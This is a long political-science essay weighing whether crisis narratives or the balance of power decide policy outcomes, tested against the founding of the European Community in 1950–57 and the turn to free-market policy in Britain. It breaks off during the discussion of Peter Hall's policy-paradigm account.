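# Do ideas or interests decide how crises end? The case against constructivist political economy, and what it means for AI strategy

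## What the two sides claim, and how a case can test them

Constructivist political economists, a school within political science, hold that people's economic interests depend partly on the ideas they use to understand their situation. They apply this view mainly to crises, such as slumps, bank panics and the collapse of a currency or an alliance. A crisis has many possible causes and cures, so someone has to interpret it before anyone can act. Constructivists conclude that whoever supplies the accepted interpretation shapes what happens next. They call such an interpretation a crisis narrative, an account of what went wrong, who is to blame and what must be done.

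Critics of the school think it has the order backwards. In their view, the people with money, votes or leverage had largely settled the outcome, and the story came later to justify it.

After a crisis, does the accepted explanation of it determine the remedy, or does the balance of power? The answer matters to anyone who wants a measure adopted after a disaster, such as a banking law or an international agreement on AI. Their limited staff and money should go into explaining the crisis early and widely if the explanation determines the remedy, and into building a coalition if power does. A coalition here means groups with different aims that commit resources or votes to the same measure.

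### How ideas are supposed to work

The political scientist Mark Blyth gave one of the fullest versions of the argument in *Great Transformations* (Blyth 2012, first published in 2002). The book examines the two periods of the twentieth century in which capitalist countries rebuilt their economic institutions. In the 1930s labour demanded that the state soften the effects of the market. In the 1970s business, which had gained least from the institutions that followed, set out to overturn them. Blyth took this pattern from Karl Polanyi, who saw the spread of markets and the reaction against it as a single "double movement".

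Blyth adds an explanation of why it takes ideas to get from a grievance to a new institution. He starts from Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people cannot attach probabilities to outcomes and so cannot calculate what serves them. Uncertainty in economics usually means something milder. A lobbyist in Washington may not know how a vote will go, but she knows what she wants and can estimate the odds. Vivien Schmidt (2008), in *Discursive Institutionalism*, reports Blyth's contrast between the US Congress, where people can make such calculations, and the global economy, where they may be unsure what their interests are.

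In Blyth's scheme, a deep slump moves people from calculable risk into Knightian uncertainty. A factory owner in 1931 whose sales have halved could want lower wages, because wages are his largest cost, or higher wages across the country, because workers are his customers. He cannot tell from his balance sheet which would help him more. An economic idea, such as that the slump comes from too little spending, gives him a diagnosis and with it an interest. Once others share the diagnosis, they can act together because they agree on a goal. They can then use the idea to blame existing institutions for the slump, and those institutions lose their defenders. The idea also serves as a plan for the replacements, because a diagnosis of too little spending implies a state that spends. Afterwards, the new institutions hold as long as people share the idea, because they then expect the same things of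 one another.

In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of his book, Blyth (2012) denies that class alignments or "materially given coalitions" can account for large institutional change. He grants that structures matter, but says they "do not come with an instruction sheet". His article *Structures Do Not Come with an Instruction Sheet* (2003) argues against the habit of treating interests as ready-made explanations.

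This all depends on how uncertain people are. According to Schmidt, Blyth accepts explanations based on interests where the world is stable enough for people to calculate, but thinks much of what social scientists study is not that stable. An ordinary quarrel over a subsidy would probably fall outside his theory. A crisis can also be terrifying without involving Knightian uncertainty, as when the directors of a bank that will be insolvent on Monday know exactly what they want.

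Colin Hay, of Sciences Po in Paris, gives ideas an earlier role than Blyth, for whom they matter once a crisis has arrived. *Good in a crisis* (Hay 2016) holds that narration helps turn a run of bad events into a crisis, and into one kind of crisis instead of another. Its main example is the global financial crisis, which politicians could present as a crisis of public debt or of growth. Cutting the deficit is a logical response to too much debt but an odd one to too little growth, and the remedies for the two problems take money from different people. People tell these accounts while the events are under way and act on them, which changes how the events unfold, so Hay insists that the accounts are not "retrospective rationalisations".

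Hay considers crises real in the same way that money is real. He uses the philosopher John Searle's distinction between brute facts, such as mountains, which would exist if nobody had a word for them, and social facts, which exist because people agree that they do. The ten-euro note in Hay's pocket is physically a scrap of paper, and is worth ten euros because people agree that it is. He can still settle his bar tab with it, and he cannot wish it into a twenty. Votes, marriages and governments are also social facts, and Hay argues that crises are too. Oscar Larsson accused him of reducing ideas to the contents of individual minds, which would suggest that people can change an institution just by thinking differently about it. Hay (2017), in *The Interdependence of Intra- and Inter-Subjectivity in Constructivist Institutionalism*, replied that people hold social facts in common by definition,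 so nobody can think one away alone. He also grants that the facts limit which narratives are credible.

The defence works, but it proves less than constructivists sometimes need. Even if a government's debt exists only by agreement, the finance minister still has to pay it when it falls due. People could in principle agree otherwise, but that does not show that anyone could have persuaded them to do so in the weeks available. Hay's own example of a bank note illustrates this.

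Hay treats self-interest in the same way. He notes that he is white, male, a professor and a public employee, and that he would reach different conclusions about what serves him depending on which description he identified with most. Parties and colleagues compete to persuade him. But the state pays his salary whichever description he prefers, which narrows the range of sensible conclusions, though probably not to one.

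Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, calls her version discursive institutionalism. She explains institutional change through ideas and the discourse that conveys them, and complains that her colleagues have written a great deal about ideas but very little about how people communicate them. By discourse she means who said what to whom, where, when and why. She distinguishes coordinative discourse, in which civil servants, experts, politicians and organised interests work out a policy among themselves, from communicative discourse, in which leaders then defend the policy to the public, and opponents, journalists and voters respond.

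Which of these matters more depends on the constitution. In Britain or France a single authority can decide without consulting much, so its leaders have to win the public over. In Germany or Italy many parties must consent, so the persuasion that matters most happens within the negotiations, and leaders keep their public explanations vague to avoid upsetting the bargain. Schmidt also sorts ideas by depth: particular policies, the programmes that define the problems those policies address, and the public philosophies that people seldom question outside a crisis. She accepts that material reality exists and writes that most of her colleagues do too. They object only to the phrase "material interests", because it implies that circumstances alone determine how people respond to them. She also concedes that most ideas and discourse reinforce what already exists.

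### Three objections

Materialists object that the balance of class or economic power decides policy and selects the ideas that justify it. They can accept that people believe those ideas. A dozen explanations circulate in any crisis, but the ones that suit newspaper owners, large employers and the funders of research institutes get repeated until they seem obvious, while the rest reach few people. Vivek Chibber and Damien Cahill have pressed this objection against the usual history of the turn to free-market policy. Constructivists are vulnerable to it. *How do crises lead to change?*, a study of how Indonesia came to liberalise its capital controls, accepts that persuasion matters because a crisis keeps people from grasping what they stand to gain or lose, but finds that constructivists have yet to specify the conditions under which one new idea beats another. The study's own answer gives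 weight to an idea's credibility with outsiders, which a materialist will take as a concession if those outsiders are lenders.

Rationalists object that actors pursue known interests, and that ideas at most help them choose among outcomes they would all accept. For example, two friends who have agreed to meet in Paris, but not where, will both think of the Eiffel Tower. They already wanted to meet, and the shared idea only settles where. Rationalists have similarly described ideas as road maps, switches and focal points. *A Theory of Institutional Change* (2002), the theory chapter of Blyth's book, criticizes this for using ideas as "fillers" for holes in a theory that was already complete without them. The description is fair, but it hardly refutes the rationalists, because fillers are enough if the holes are small.

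Structural power is the influence a firm or investor has, without lobbying, because governments need its investment. A minister drafting a tax on factories will wonder which would close, even if nobody has lobbied her. Narratives then seem not to matter, because the constraint is the same whatever she believes about the causes of the crisis. Constructivists answer that she acts on a forecast of what investors will do, and that such forecasts are themselves ideas, often untested. Hay counts the "imperatives" of globalisation among them. Stephen Bell and Schmidt have disagreed in print about how much room these constraints leave for ideas.

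Hay defines power as the capacity to settle an ambiguous situation authoritatively, and treats success in narrating a crisis as an indicator of it. A materialist can accept this and ask where the capacity comes from. If it comes from wealth and office, the materialist and constructivist accounts are hard to tell apart. To distinguish them, constructivists need cases in which the weaker side got its story accepted. Schmidt offers one from David Art's work on Germany. Helmut Kohl, the conservative Chancellor and the country's most powerful politician, opened a debate in order to "normalise" Germany's view of its Nazi past, but he lost control of it and the left's account became the accepted one. However, no investor's money depended on the result, so a materialist can easily concede the case.

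### The same crisis, read four ways

Suppose a country loses its electricity for nine days in January and several hundred people die. Four private companies generate the power under a price cap. Some people blame the companies for saving money by leaving their plants unprotected against frost, and want frost protection to be mandatory and inspected. Others say the cap left the companies too little to invest, and want it lifted. The companies are rich and organised, and the government needs them to build new plants. Households are angry but unorganised. The big factories could support either side because they want reliable power but dread higher prices.

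A constructivist expects the remedy to depend on which account of the crisis people come to accept, and thinks the factory owners could support either remedy until then. If an official inquiry blames the companies' frost protection in the first weeks, the factory owners come to see themselves as the companies' victims, and the inspections become law. A neighbouring country with the same companies and the same weather could lift its cap instead if people there accepted a different account.

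A materialist expects the government to lift the cap. The companies will pay for research and advertising that blame it, and if the public blames the companies anyway, the inspection law will be weak or go unenforced. A rationalist asks what each party would accept. The companies, the factories and the government would all prefer some scheme for reliable power to another blackout, so they will agree on one. A good story may influence which of two designs they choose if all of them would accept either, but it won't persuade the factories to support a scheme that costs them more than it saves. A structural-power theorist expects the minister to lift the cap even if she privately blames the companies and no lobbyist visits her, because otherwise nobody will build power plants.

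Now suppose the cap is removed after a spring in which most newspapers blamed it, and the minister gets her new plants. Each camp can explain the result. The constructivist can point to the newspapers, the materialist to their owners, and the rationalist to a deal that suited everyone at the table. Real crises are often like this. *Projecting from a Fiction*, a study of Denmark in the recent financial crisis, argues that decision-makers coped with the uncertainty by patching together ideas from the old regime. This let them act fast, and it also favoured the people who had done well out of those ideas before, so both sides could cite Denmark as support.

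The informative cases are those in which the accepted story favors one outcome and the most powerful actors favor another. For example, the cap is removed although nearly everyone blames the companies, or the inspections become law although the companies resist them. Even then, before looking at the result, an analyst has to establish who was powerful and which story people had accepted. Otherwise the materialist can always say that the winners must have been stronger than they seemed, and the constructivist can always infer the dominant narrative from the law that passed.

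### Four tests

No case can refute the whole of constructivism. Hay acknowledges that his claims about what social facts are do not contain propositions that anyone can readily test. A case can bear on the narrower claim that the accepted story of a crisis changed the remedy, but the choice of cases can bias the result. Schmidt admits that most studies of policy ideas have a selection bias toward ideas that succeeded, which can make ideas seem more influential than they are.

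The timing test looks at what changed between the years when an idea failed and the moment a government adopted it. Governments in a crisis often adopt ideas that advocates had promoted for years without success. If a union movement had doubled in size by then, or a lobby had lost its patron, the materialist has the better case, since the idea had already failed on its own. If the balance of power had stayed the same and some pivotal group had accepted a new diagnosis, the constructivist does. But Blyth's theory also predicts the years of failure, because it holds that ideas of this kind can gain influence only once there is uncertainty. A large shock tends to create uncertainty and upset the balance of power in the same month, so an idea's success after a crisis doesn't by itself support either side. The dates are still useful, particularly against Hay. If narratives accompany events, somebody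 must have voiced the narrative before the decision, and a justification that first appears a month later is a rationalisation.

The same-interest test compares people in the same material position to see whether they divided according to their ideas. Craig Parsons's study of French leaders and the European Community depends on this kind of comparison. If people split according to their prior beliefs, their position did not dictate the choice. That counts against both materialists and rationalists, provided the choice had real stakes, since rationalists already expect a split when people are nearly indifferent. If everyone in the same position made the same choice whatever they had believed beforehand, interest looks like the better explanation.

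It is hard to show that two actors are in the "same" position, because a critic can nearly always find some finer difference in their debts, customers or constituents. Schmidt cites Sheri Berman's comparison of the German Social Democrats, who gave way before Nazism in large part because they could not think beyond their Marxism, with the Swedish Social Democrats, who were not constrained in this way and built a social democratic state. But Germany had also lost a world war, and it is hard to know how much of the contrast was due to doctrine. Comparisons inside one country, or better still inside one party, avoid much of this problem. But while a split shows that ideas sorted people into camps, power may still have decided which camp won.

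The same-idea test reverses the comparison, using places or moments where people accepted the same account but different groups held power. If the remedies differed along with the power, the account had little influence on them. If the remedies matched despite the difference in power, that is strong evidence for constructivists, unless some outside pressure, such as a common creditor, pushed every government the same way. The risk is assuming that people who use the same words mean the same thing. Schmidt notes that British and French leaders could both endorse a "European army" while understanding radically different things by it.

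Leaders also differ in how they present an idea. Schmidt compares Britain, where Margaret Thatcher argued for her free-market reforms in public as she made them and won lasting acceptance, with New Zealand, where Finance Minister Roger Douglas assumed that people would come to believe in his reforms afterwards, and many did not. She says that only the discourse differs between the two cases. That may be so, but both governments carried out their reforms, so the comparison is evidence that discourse affects how well the public accepts a remedy. It is weak evidence on the harder question of which remedy governments choose.

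The private-record test compares minutes, diaries and letters with speeches. If ministers reason in private in the terms they use on television, the public story was more than a cover. If the minutes are full of creditors and seat counts that never appear in the speeches, it probably was a cover. A gap alone is weaker evidence of a cover than it looks, because Schmidt's distinction between coordinative and communicative discourse leads one to expect gaps. In an example Schmidt takes from Jolyon Howorth, Tony Blair essentially accepted the concept of a European army in talks with other governments but denied the label at home once the tabloids had raised the alarm. His public words were tactical, but his private position was still an idea about European defence, and the gap doesn't show where he got it.

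Private and public records can also mislead when they agree. People who write minutes know that others will read them. A minister may be sincere but hold her post because her beliefs suit the people who put her there, which is the materialist's selection argument again. Structural power leaves few written traces, because people rarely record what everyone in the room takes for granted. Archives open slowly, so analysts of recent events must rely on leaks, memoirs and testimony, all of which come from people with something to defend.

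### Whether narratives and coalitions are alternatives

Blyth would not accept that spending on a narrative and spending on a coalition are separate choices. In his account, an idea gives people a common diagnosis, which enables them to form a coalition. Hay, borrowing Blyth's term, writes of shared interests becoming "actionable". On this view, a narrative is a tool for building coalitions, perhaps the main one. Materialists think that circumstances had already aligned the allies and that the slogan was added late.

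*Great Transformations* gives some support to both sides. Blyth rejects the view that material position determines coalitions, yet the main actors in his two periods are labour and business, groups that anyone could have identified from their place in the economy before any economist had spoken. That place supplied their grievance and much of their membership. The two sides disagree about whether it also supplied their programme.

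The order of events can help show which account fits a given case. Sometimes groups join one after another for their own reasons, each with a different explanation of what went wrong, and the measure passes without a shared story. Blyth's account fits better where groups were indifferent or hostile to one another, a common diagnosis spread, and they then united behind it. In the first situation an organiser can offer each group its own reason to sign, but in the second she has to get the diagnosis accepted before she can organise the groups.

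## The founding of the European Community, 1950–57

Six west European countries (France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) spent the 1950s building institutions with powers over their own governments. In May 1950 France proposed the European Coal and Steel Community, which put both industries under a joint authority. A plan for a common army, the European Defence Community, failed when the French parliament rejected it in August 1954. In March 1957 the six signed the Treaties of Rome, creating the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of today's European Union. Its members promised to remove trade barriers among themselves on an automatic timetable, under a Commission partly independent of the governments.

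The six founding states could have chosen the looser trade cooperation among more countries that Britain wanted, run through the OEEC, the sixteen-member body that had shared out American Marshall aid. Most German, Dutch and Belgian leaders preferred this, but they feared that France would open its markets only within a small and heavily managed group. Scholars who otherwise disagree about the case accept that there would have been no EEC without French insistence. Yet the historian Frances Lynch points out that the French government did not support the common market when the Dutch proposed it in April 1955, but signed the treaty two years later.

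### Commercial interests and bargaining power

Rationalists explain French policy by what French producers wanted. Andrew Moravcsik's *The Choice for Europe* (1998), which covers five of the Community's main decisions, gives the fullest account of this kind. In his account, firms and farmers who stand to gain or lose a lot from trade press their governments, which combine these demands into a national position. The governments then bargain, and those that could most easily do without a deal win concessions from those that need one. Finally, they give some powers to a commission or a court to hold one another to their promises, because each would like to protect its own producers while the others open their markets.

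On this account, French industry in the 1950s was weak and feared the broad free trade that Britain proposed, while French farmers had growing surpluses to sell. A small customs union with safeguards for industry and a sheltered market for food suited both. German industry wanted to export, so the German government accepted these terms. Speeches about a united Europe then helped win support for a policy that producers had already chosen.

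Moravcsik accepts that ideas sometimes matter. In a 1999 reply to reviewers, he estimated that geopolitical motives had an exceptional influence in about 20 per cent of the episodes in which governments formed their positions. He expects ideas to matter most where few organised groups have much at stake and a policy's effects are hard to predict, so they should matter more in monetary policy than in farm tariffs.

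In their edited volume *Ideas and Foreign Policy* (1993), Judith Goldstein and Robert Keohane give ideas a more regular place in explanations of policy. They presume that interests explain policy, then look for what remains unexplained. Ideas may guide people who know what they want but not which policy would achieve it. They may also help a group settle on one of several acceptable outcomes. Once a government builds an idea into an institution, the idea can keep affecting policy after the original interests have changed.

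The best-known example is Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast's account of the single market, the programme of the late 1980s to remove the remaining trade barriers inside the Community. Every government would gain if all opened their markets, and many sets of rules could have achieved this, but the governments needed to agree on what counted as cheating. In 1979 the Community's court had ruled that Germany could not ban a French blackcurrant liqueur for containing too little alcohol. The ruling led to the principle of mutual recognition, under which goods lawfully sold in one member country may be sold in the others. Garrett and Weingast argued that this familiar principle became the governments' focal point.

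That explanation would not fit France in the 1950s if French politicians disliked one another's plans so much that many preferred no new institution at all.

### Three French plans for Europe

In *Showing Ideas as Causes*, Parsons (2002) found that ideas decided how the European Community was founded. Just after the Second World War, French leaders largely agreed that Germany should stay weak. Then the Cold War began, and the United States demanded a rapid German recovery. French leaders responded with three plans.

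Supporters of a "community" Europe thought two world wars had shown that the nation-state was inadequate. They believed that weak agreements between governments would not restrain Germany, and that the Germans would accept strong controls only if France submitted to them too. That probably meant going ahead without Britain. "Confederal" politicians wanted close cooperation in broad, weak organisations that France and Britain would lead together, because they feared that Germany would dominate any smaller group. "Traditional" politicians relied on national independence, alliances and deals with one country at a time. Politicians who feared Germany could hold any of these three positions, and so could those who wanted to work with it.

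| Issue | Community | Confederal | Traditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and steel, 1950 | Coal and Steel Community | Cooperation through the OEEC or the Council of Europe | Keep the Allied authority that controlled output in the Ruhr |
| German rearmament, 1950–54 | European Defence Community | A looser organisation under Franco-British direction | No rearmament, or an ordinary alliance |
| Trade and atomic energy, 1955–57 | EEC and Euratom, an atomic energy community | OEEC agreements | Contracts between pairs of countries |

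Parsons's method is a strict form of the same-interest test. Imagine two French diplomats in 1950 who work in the same office and have similar backgrounds and party sympathies. One wants a federation with Germany and the other an informal partnership with Britain. One such pair proves little, so Parsons looks for the same disagreement across parties, ministries and economic groups. The disagreement must also last through the actual decisions, to show that people were not just airing options. And the people involved must say and write that their beliefs differ from their colleagues'.

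The Foreign Ministry comes close to the office he imagines. Hervé Alphand, a senior diplomat, supported the coal and steel plan. His deputy Olivier Wormser worked with Finance Ministry officials to move the talks into the OEEC. Other officials under Alphand were preparing to strengthen the Ruhr controls that the plan would abolish. René Massigli, an ambassador, recalled fighting the plan because "I could not conceive Europe without Great Britain."

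The parties split as well. Parsons says that about a third of the governing coalition's deputies welcomed the coal and steel plan, though his party-by-party estimates add up to only about 110 of 413. On the European army in 1954, the Socialists divided 50 for and 53 against, the Radicals and a small allied party 41 to 44, and the conservative Independents 66 to 28. The Christian Democrats stayed together only by expelling several members.

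The evidence on economic sectors is more mixed. The army treaty guaranteed contracts for French aircraft makers, yet Marcel Dassault, an aircraft magnate and Gaullist deputy, opposed it. Textile and steel firms expected to lose and campaigned for rejection, but some of the conservative politicians who usually spoke for them supported the treaty. French business associations were almost unanimously against the community plans throughout. Among officials, those in the Ministry of Industry who dealt with the firms every day were the least divided over coal and steel. Position did predict opinion among people with a direct commercial stake, as a rationalist would expect. But this makes the result harder for Moravcsik to explain, because the side that business opposed won twice.

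Parsons draws on French Foreign Ministry files, published diplomatic papers, memoirs, earlier histories and his own interviews, including several with advisers and diplomats who had worked for Charles de Gaulle. He admits that much of the evidence supports only estimates. French leaders avoided parliamentary votes that set the three plans against one another, and opinion polls never compared them.

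### How a minority plan became policy

Parsons also works out how each camp ranked the plans. Community supporters put the confederal plan second and the traditional one last. Confederalists and traditionalists put each other's plans second and the community plan last. If the camps were of equal size, the confederal plan would beat either rival by two to one in a head-to-head vote, and the community plan would lose to both. A focal point would not help the community supporters either, since the natural compromise was the confederal plan.

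The community plan passed because its supporters held the right offices and had concessions to offer. Robert Schuman, the foreign minister in 1950, worked with the planning chief Jean Monnet to keep other officials out of the coal and steel negotiations. By the time deputies voted in late 1951, he had bargained away the Ruhr controls and alienated the British, and could tell critics that rejecting the plan would leave Germany with no supervision at all. The coalition was already quarrelling over religious schools and social policy, and its members did not want another split. Schuman also won votes with concessions on colonial policy.

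He tried much the same with the army, but in March 1952 the coalition broke up over schools and social policy. The Socialists went into opposition and no longer had to support the government. The Gaullists, who opposed the army treaty, joined the majority and insisted on Schuman's removal. After parliament rejected the army, Pierre Mendès France, the confederalist prime minister, needed only four weeks to negotiate the Western European Union, a looser body that included Britain.

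Nearly everyone thought the community plan was finished. It was revived partly because Antoine Pinay, the French foreign minister, agreed to a study of the common market when the six met at Messina in 1955, although his government had ruled out even discussing it. French ministries disliked the resulting report. The Finance Ministry had already calculated that 70 per cent of France's imports from OEEC countries came from the other members of the proposed market, so the smaller group offered little protection. The common market's timetable was also automatic, whereas OEEC rules let a government impose safeguards as it saw fit. In July 1956 the business representatives on the French Economic Council voted unanimously to move the talks to the OEEC.

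By then France had a Socialist prime minister, Guy Mollet. The left had narrowly won the January election on social policy, and most people expected Mendès France to lead the government. President René Coty chose Mollet, who supported the community plan and made the treaty his main goal against the wishes of most of his ministers. A history published by CVCE, a research centre in Luxembourg, also lists the Mollet government's commitment, the method of negotiation and German support among the main reasons France accepted the treaty.

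Parsons finds that in 1955 farmers, whose lobbying supposedly produced this policy, opposed supranational bodies and wanted to keep selling under contracts with individual countries. One internal document from February 1956 warned that consulting interest groups would "lead very rapidly to a negative assessment." Mollet's team then lobbied the farmers, telling them that the EEC would bring stable export contracts, and their organisations endorsed the talks that summer. This is only weak evidence that narratives create interests, because the farmers wanted export contracts throughout and changed only their view of whether the treaty would provide them.

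Parliament ratified the treaties in July 1957 by 342 votes to 239. According to Parsons, about fifty Socialists who had opposed the army felt unable to reject a treaty so closely associated with their leader, Mollet, and at least twenty opposition deputies voted yes only to support his stand against Algerian independence. If those seventy had voted no, the treaties would have failed by 37 votes.

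The community camp held about the same share of parliament in late 1956 as in 1950, no more than a third. It won in 1951 and 1957 and lost in 1954, so a change in the idea's popularity can't explain the results. Control of office and the make-up of the coalition explain them better. Ideas explain why Schuman and Mollet used their political influence to push this plan when others would have been politically easier.

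### Could hidden interests explain the split?

A sceptic might look for a finer difference between the two diplomats, and Parsons considers several. Daniel Lerner found no regional pattern in the vote on the army, and Erling Bjøl found none among the factions within the parties. Parsons saw no sign that people took sides to advance their careers, and thinks that disagreeing with one's own organisation is usually a disadvantage. Differences in wartime experience or upbringing may well have mattered, but they would explain how someone came to hold a belief and do not amount to a present interest in one of the plans.

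The recollections are weaker evidence. A politician writing memoirs twenty years later has reason to describe a tactical choice as a matter of principle. But the votes and internal papers of 1956 don't depend on memory, and they show much the same divisions.

Security might have been the real interest. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2007), in *Uneven Power and the Pursuit of Peace*, argues that states of unequal power can use integration as a credible commitment, and therefore as an alternative to preventive war. This argument may help explain why France wanted something done about Germany, but it can't explain why French politicians, who all faced the same danger, disagreed about the remedy.

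Something may still have selected leaders with pro-community beliefs. Parsons says that Schuman, Pinay and Mollet did not owe their power to their views on Europe. By his own account, though, Coty picked Mollet partly because they shared pro-community sympathies, and the Gaullists forced Schuman out while the army treaty was at stake. Views on Europe evidently had some influence on who held office. This weakens the claim that the leaders' beliefs were unconnected to their rise, but it doesn't support the interest-based account, since Coty's sympathies were also ideas. The selection was probably not systematic, because confederalists also held high office in those years, and Mendès France used his to build the Western European Union.

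Another objection is that France would have reached the EEC anyway, since de Gaulle, a traditionalist, kept it after returning to power in 1958. Moravcsik reports that the primary evidence on de Gaulle's European decisions favours economic motives by about five to one. Parsons replies that de Gaulle inherited the EEC. In 1957 de Gaulle had told an ally that once in power "we will tear up those treaties." In September 1958 the German Chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, made the EEC a condition of supporting de Gaulle's plans, and the treaty happened to exclude Britain, as de Gaulle wished. Sutton, in *France and the Construction of Europe*, quotes a similar judgement, that de Gaulle would not have signed the treaties himself.

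Both sides could be right, since de Gaulle may have kept the EEC for commercial reasons and still never have asked for it in 1956. Parsons adds that Germany had accepted French terms only because the French economy was weak. The French economy grew fast after 1959, so a later French leader would have found the same terms hard to get. That is speculation, although Moravcsik's own counterfactual points the same way. Jupille and Parsons (2022), in *Was Anybody Ever a Liberal Intergovernmentalist?*, quote a passage of his book that describes something close to the British free trade area, with agriculture left to deals between individual countries. They read this as the outcome his theory's forces would have produced alone. Moravcsik also accepts that geopolitical ideas helped persuade Germany to take a customs union over a free trade area, once its core economic interests were safe.

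Parsons acknowledges that his case cannot prove that ideas matter everywhere. His method detects them only where they cut across other loyalties, and would miss a belief that a whole ministry or class shared, however influential it was. Leaders also need room to act on their beliefs. French leaders had it because there were at least three workable options, few voters were following the issue, and their coalitions held together for other reasons. A finance minister facing a united banking lobby and an angry public would have much less.

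### Moravcsik's criticism of constructivist work

Moravcsik (1999), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, reviewed a collection of constructivist articles on European integration and complained that hardly any of their claims could be proved false. He argued that everyone in politics has ideas, which usually fit what they are doing, so showing this fit doesn't prove that the ideas caused the action. European negotiators also needed telephones, but nobody would say that telephones caused integration. Ideas might only be "transmission belts" for interests. He also denied that a link between crises and new ideas is distinctively constructivist, since rationalists too expect people to drop a belief when it stops serving their purposes.

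Thomas Diez argued in one of the articles that the British habit of talking about a free trade area made it easier for Britain to apply to join the Community in 1961. To test this, Moravcsik reasoned that if the application depended on a gradual change in what British officials could imagine, they should not have foreseen it. But as early as 1956 they were arguing that Britain would soon have to join if the EEC succeeded and the British alternative failed.

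Risse and Wiener (1999), in *…Something rotten and the social construction of social constructivism*, replied, much as Hay does, that nobody can test constructivism as such, any more than they can test rational choice, but that particular claims drawn from it should compete with others. On crises, they argued that rationalists can explain why people change strategy, whereas constructivists try to explain why people change their minds about what their interests are. They conceded that they could not yet say which events would change people's minds in this way. The distinction is useful, but without such a prediction it doesn't answer Moravcsik's complaint.

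*Showing Ideas as Causes* meets this standard better, because Parsons would have been wrong if the French evidence had shown that close colleagues mostly agreed. In *Bringing Constructivist Integration Theory Out of the Clouds* (2001), Moravcsik argues that constructivists must also explain where beliefs come from in order to show that those beliefs are independent of interests. Parsons treats that as a separate question. He seems right for this purpose, because a belief that doesn't follow from anyone's present interests can affect a decision whatever its origin. They also disagree about what French farmers and manufacturers wanted in 1955 and 1956. Moravcsik finds clear majorities behind the government's choice, while Parsons finds that most of the organisations were hostile until Mollet's team worked to win them over.

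### Suez, Algeria and the defeat of 1954

The founding of the Community is only loosely a crisis outcome. The closest France came to the uncertainty Blyth describes was in 1947, when American pressure for German recovery made the old French policy unworkable and nobody knew what should replace it. But by 1950 most politicians had chosen a plan, and they kept to it for years. Parsons found no sceptics who changed their minds because of Monnet's campaigning. The problem was disagreement among French leaders who were each fairly sure of the answer.

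The defeat of the plan for a European army in 1954 was a failure of the community idea itself, and might have discredited it for good. It gave the other two camps the initiative for about a year but changed few minds.

In the autumn of 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal, and had to stop under American pressure. Mollet met Adenauer in early November, at the height of the crisis, and gave up his objections to automatic trade liberalisation. This timing makes Suez a more promising candidate for a shock that pushed France towards Germany and produced the treaty, but Parsons reports that recent histories, including Moravcsik's, agree that both leaders had decided on the compromise before the crisis. Finance officials and Socialist ministers also went on complaining afterwards, which suggests that Suez had not converted them.

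The public had little part in this. In an October 1950 poll only 9 per cent of French voters could identify the basic features of the coal and steel plan, and in May 1953 60 per cent didn't know whether France had ratified the army treaty. No account of Europe's troubles had won general acceptance when the EEC treaty passed, which is awkward for Hay, who gives great weight to competing public narratives. The crisis on people's minds in July 1957 was the war in Algeria. It won Mollet some votes from deputies who disliked his treaty, and drew so much attention away from Europe that only thirty deputies turned up to vote in person.

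## The turn to free-market policy in the 1970s and 1980s

For about thirty years after the Second World War, most Western governments tried to keep unemployment low by managing total spending. They spent more or cut taxes in a slump and did the reverse in a boom, a policy they drew from the British economist John Maynard Keynes. Most also expanded their welfare states and bargained with strong trade unions. Then in the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together. Margaret Thatcher came to power in Britain in 1979 and Ronald Reagan won the American presidency in 1980, both promising lower taxes and a smaller state, and many other governments later moved the same way. Scholars call this programme neoliberalism. Schmidt and Thatcher (2013), in *Theorizing ideational continuity*, define its core as a commitment to market competition and a limited state. (This Thatcher is Mark Thatcher, a political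 scientist, and not the prime minister's son.)

Business was largely on the winning side of the turn to free-market policy, so this case fits the materialist account far better than that of France in the 1950s, where business associations opposed the plan that won.

The economist Milton Friedman, the programme's most famous advocate, wrote in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (Friedman 1962) that only a crisis produces real change, and that when one comes "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought that people like himself should develop alternatives and keep them available until "the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable". People who draft policies before a disaster often quote this as a reason to have a plan ready.

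On its own, the remark sounds like constructivism, but in the same preface Friedman denied that his books, or Friedrich Hayek's, had changed public opinion. He credited experience: inflation, high taxes, the Vietnam War, and disappointment with Russia, China, Britain and America's own reform programmes. His evidence was that the same ideas did much better later. Barry Goldwater lost the 1964 presidential election overwhelmingly, and Reagan won by a wide margin in 1980 with what Friedman considered essentially the same programme. No major national newspaper or magazine in the United States reviewed *Capitalism and Freedom*, which took eighteen years to sell 400,000 copies. *Free to Choose*, which he and his wife Rose published in 1980 with the same philosophy, sold about that many hardcovers in a year.

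### Hall's account of Britain

*Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall, 1993) gives the best-known ideas-based account of the turn, covering British economic policy from 1970 to 1989. Peter Hall, a political scientist, separates the goals of a policy from its instruments and their settings. If the goal is to relieve poverty among old people, a state pension is an instrument and the weekly payment is its setting. Governments change settings every year and instruments now and then. Rarely, they also change the goals, which Hall calls third-order change.

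Policy goals rarely change, because officials work within what Hall calls a policy paradigm, by analogy with Thomas Kuhn's account of science. This is a framework of ideas about what the problems are, which goals a government can reach and which instruments will reach them. Officials take most of it for granted, since it is built into the words they use at work. Supporters of rival paradigms also disagree about what the evidence means, so no technical finding can settle which paradigm is right. The choice depends on politics, particularly on whom politicians come to regard as an authority.

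In Britain, adherents of the Keynesian paradigm believed that the private economy is unstable and needs regular correction. Monetarists, who challenged them, believed that it is stable, that inflation comes from letting the money supply grow too fast, and that unemployment settles at a "natural rate" that government spending cannot lower for long. Keynesian officials could neither predict nor fully explain the simultaneous rise in prices and unemployment, and they made expensive mistakes. In March 1974 the Treasury misjudged the effect of higher oil prices and raised taxes on companies, then had to offer them emergency relief that autumn. In 1976 an attempt to lower the pound slightly started a run on it, which ended with an International Monetary Fund loan and severe spending cuts.

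Governments also tried incomes policies, which were negotiated limits on wage increases. These took years of painful talks with the unions and undermined one of Keynesianism's main attractions, its promise to steer the economy without interfering with individual firms and workers. As the Treasury lost authority, research institutes, City brokers and newspapers offered the public their own forecasts and diagnoses.

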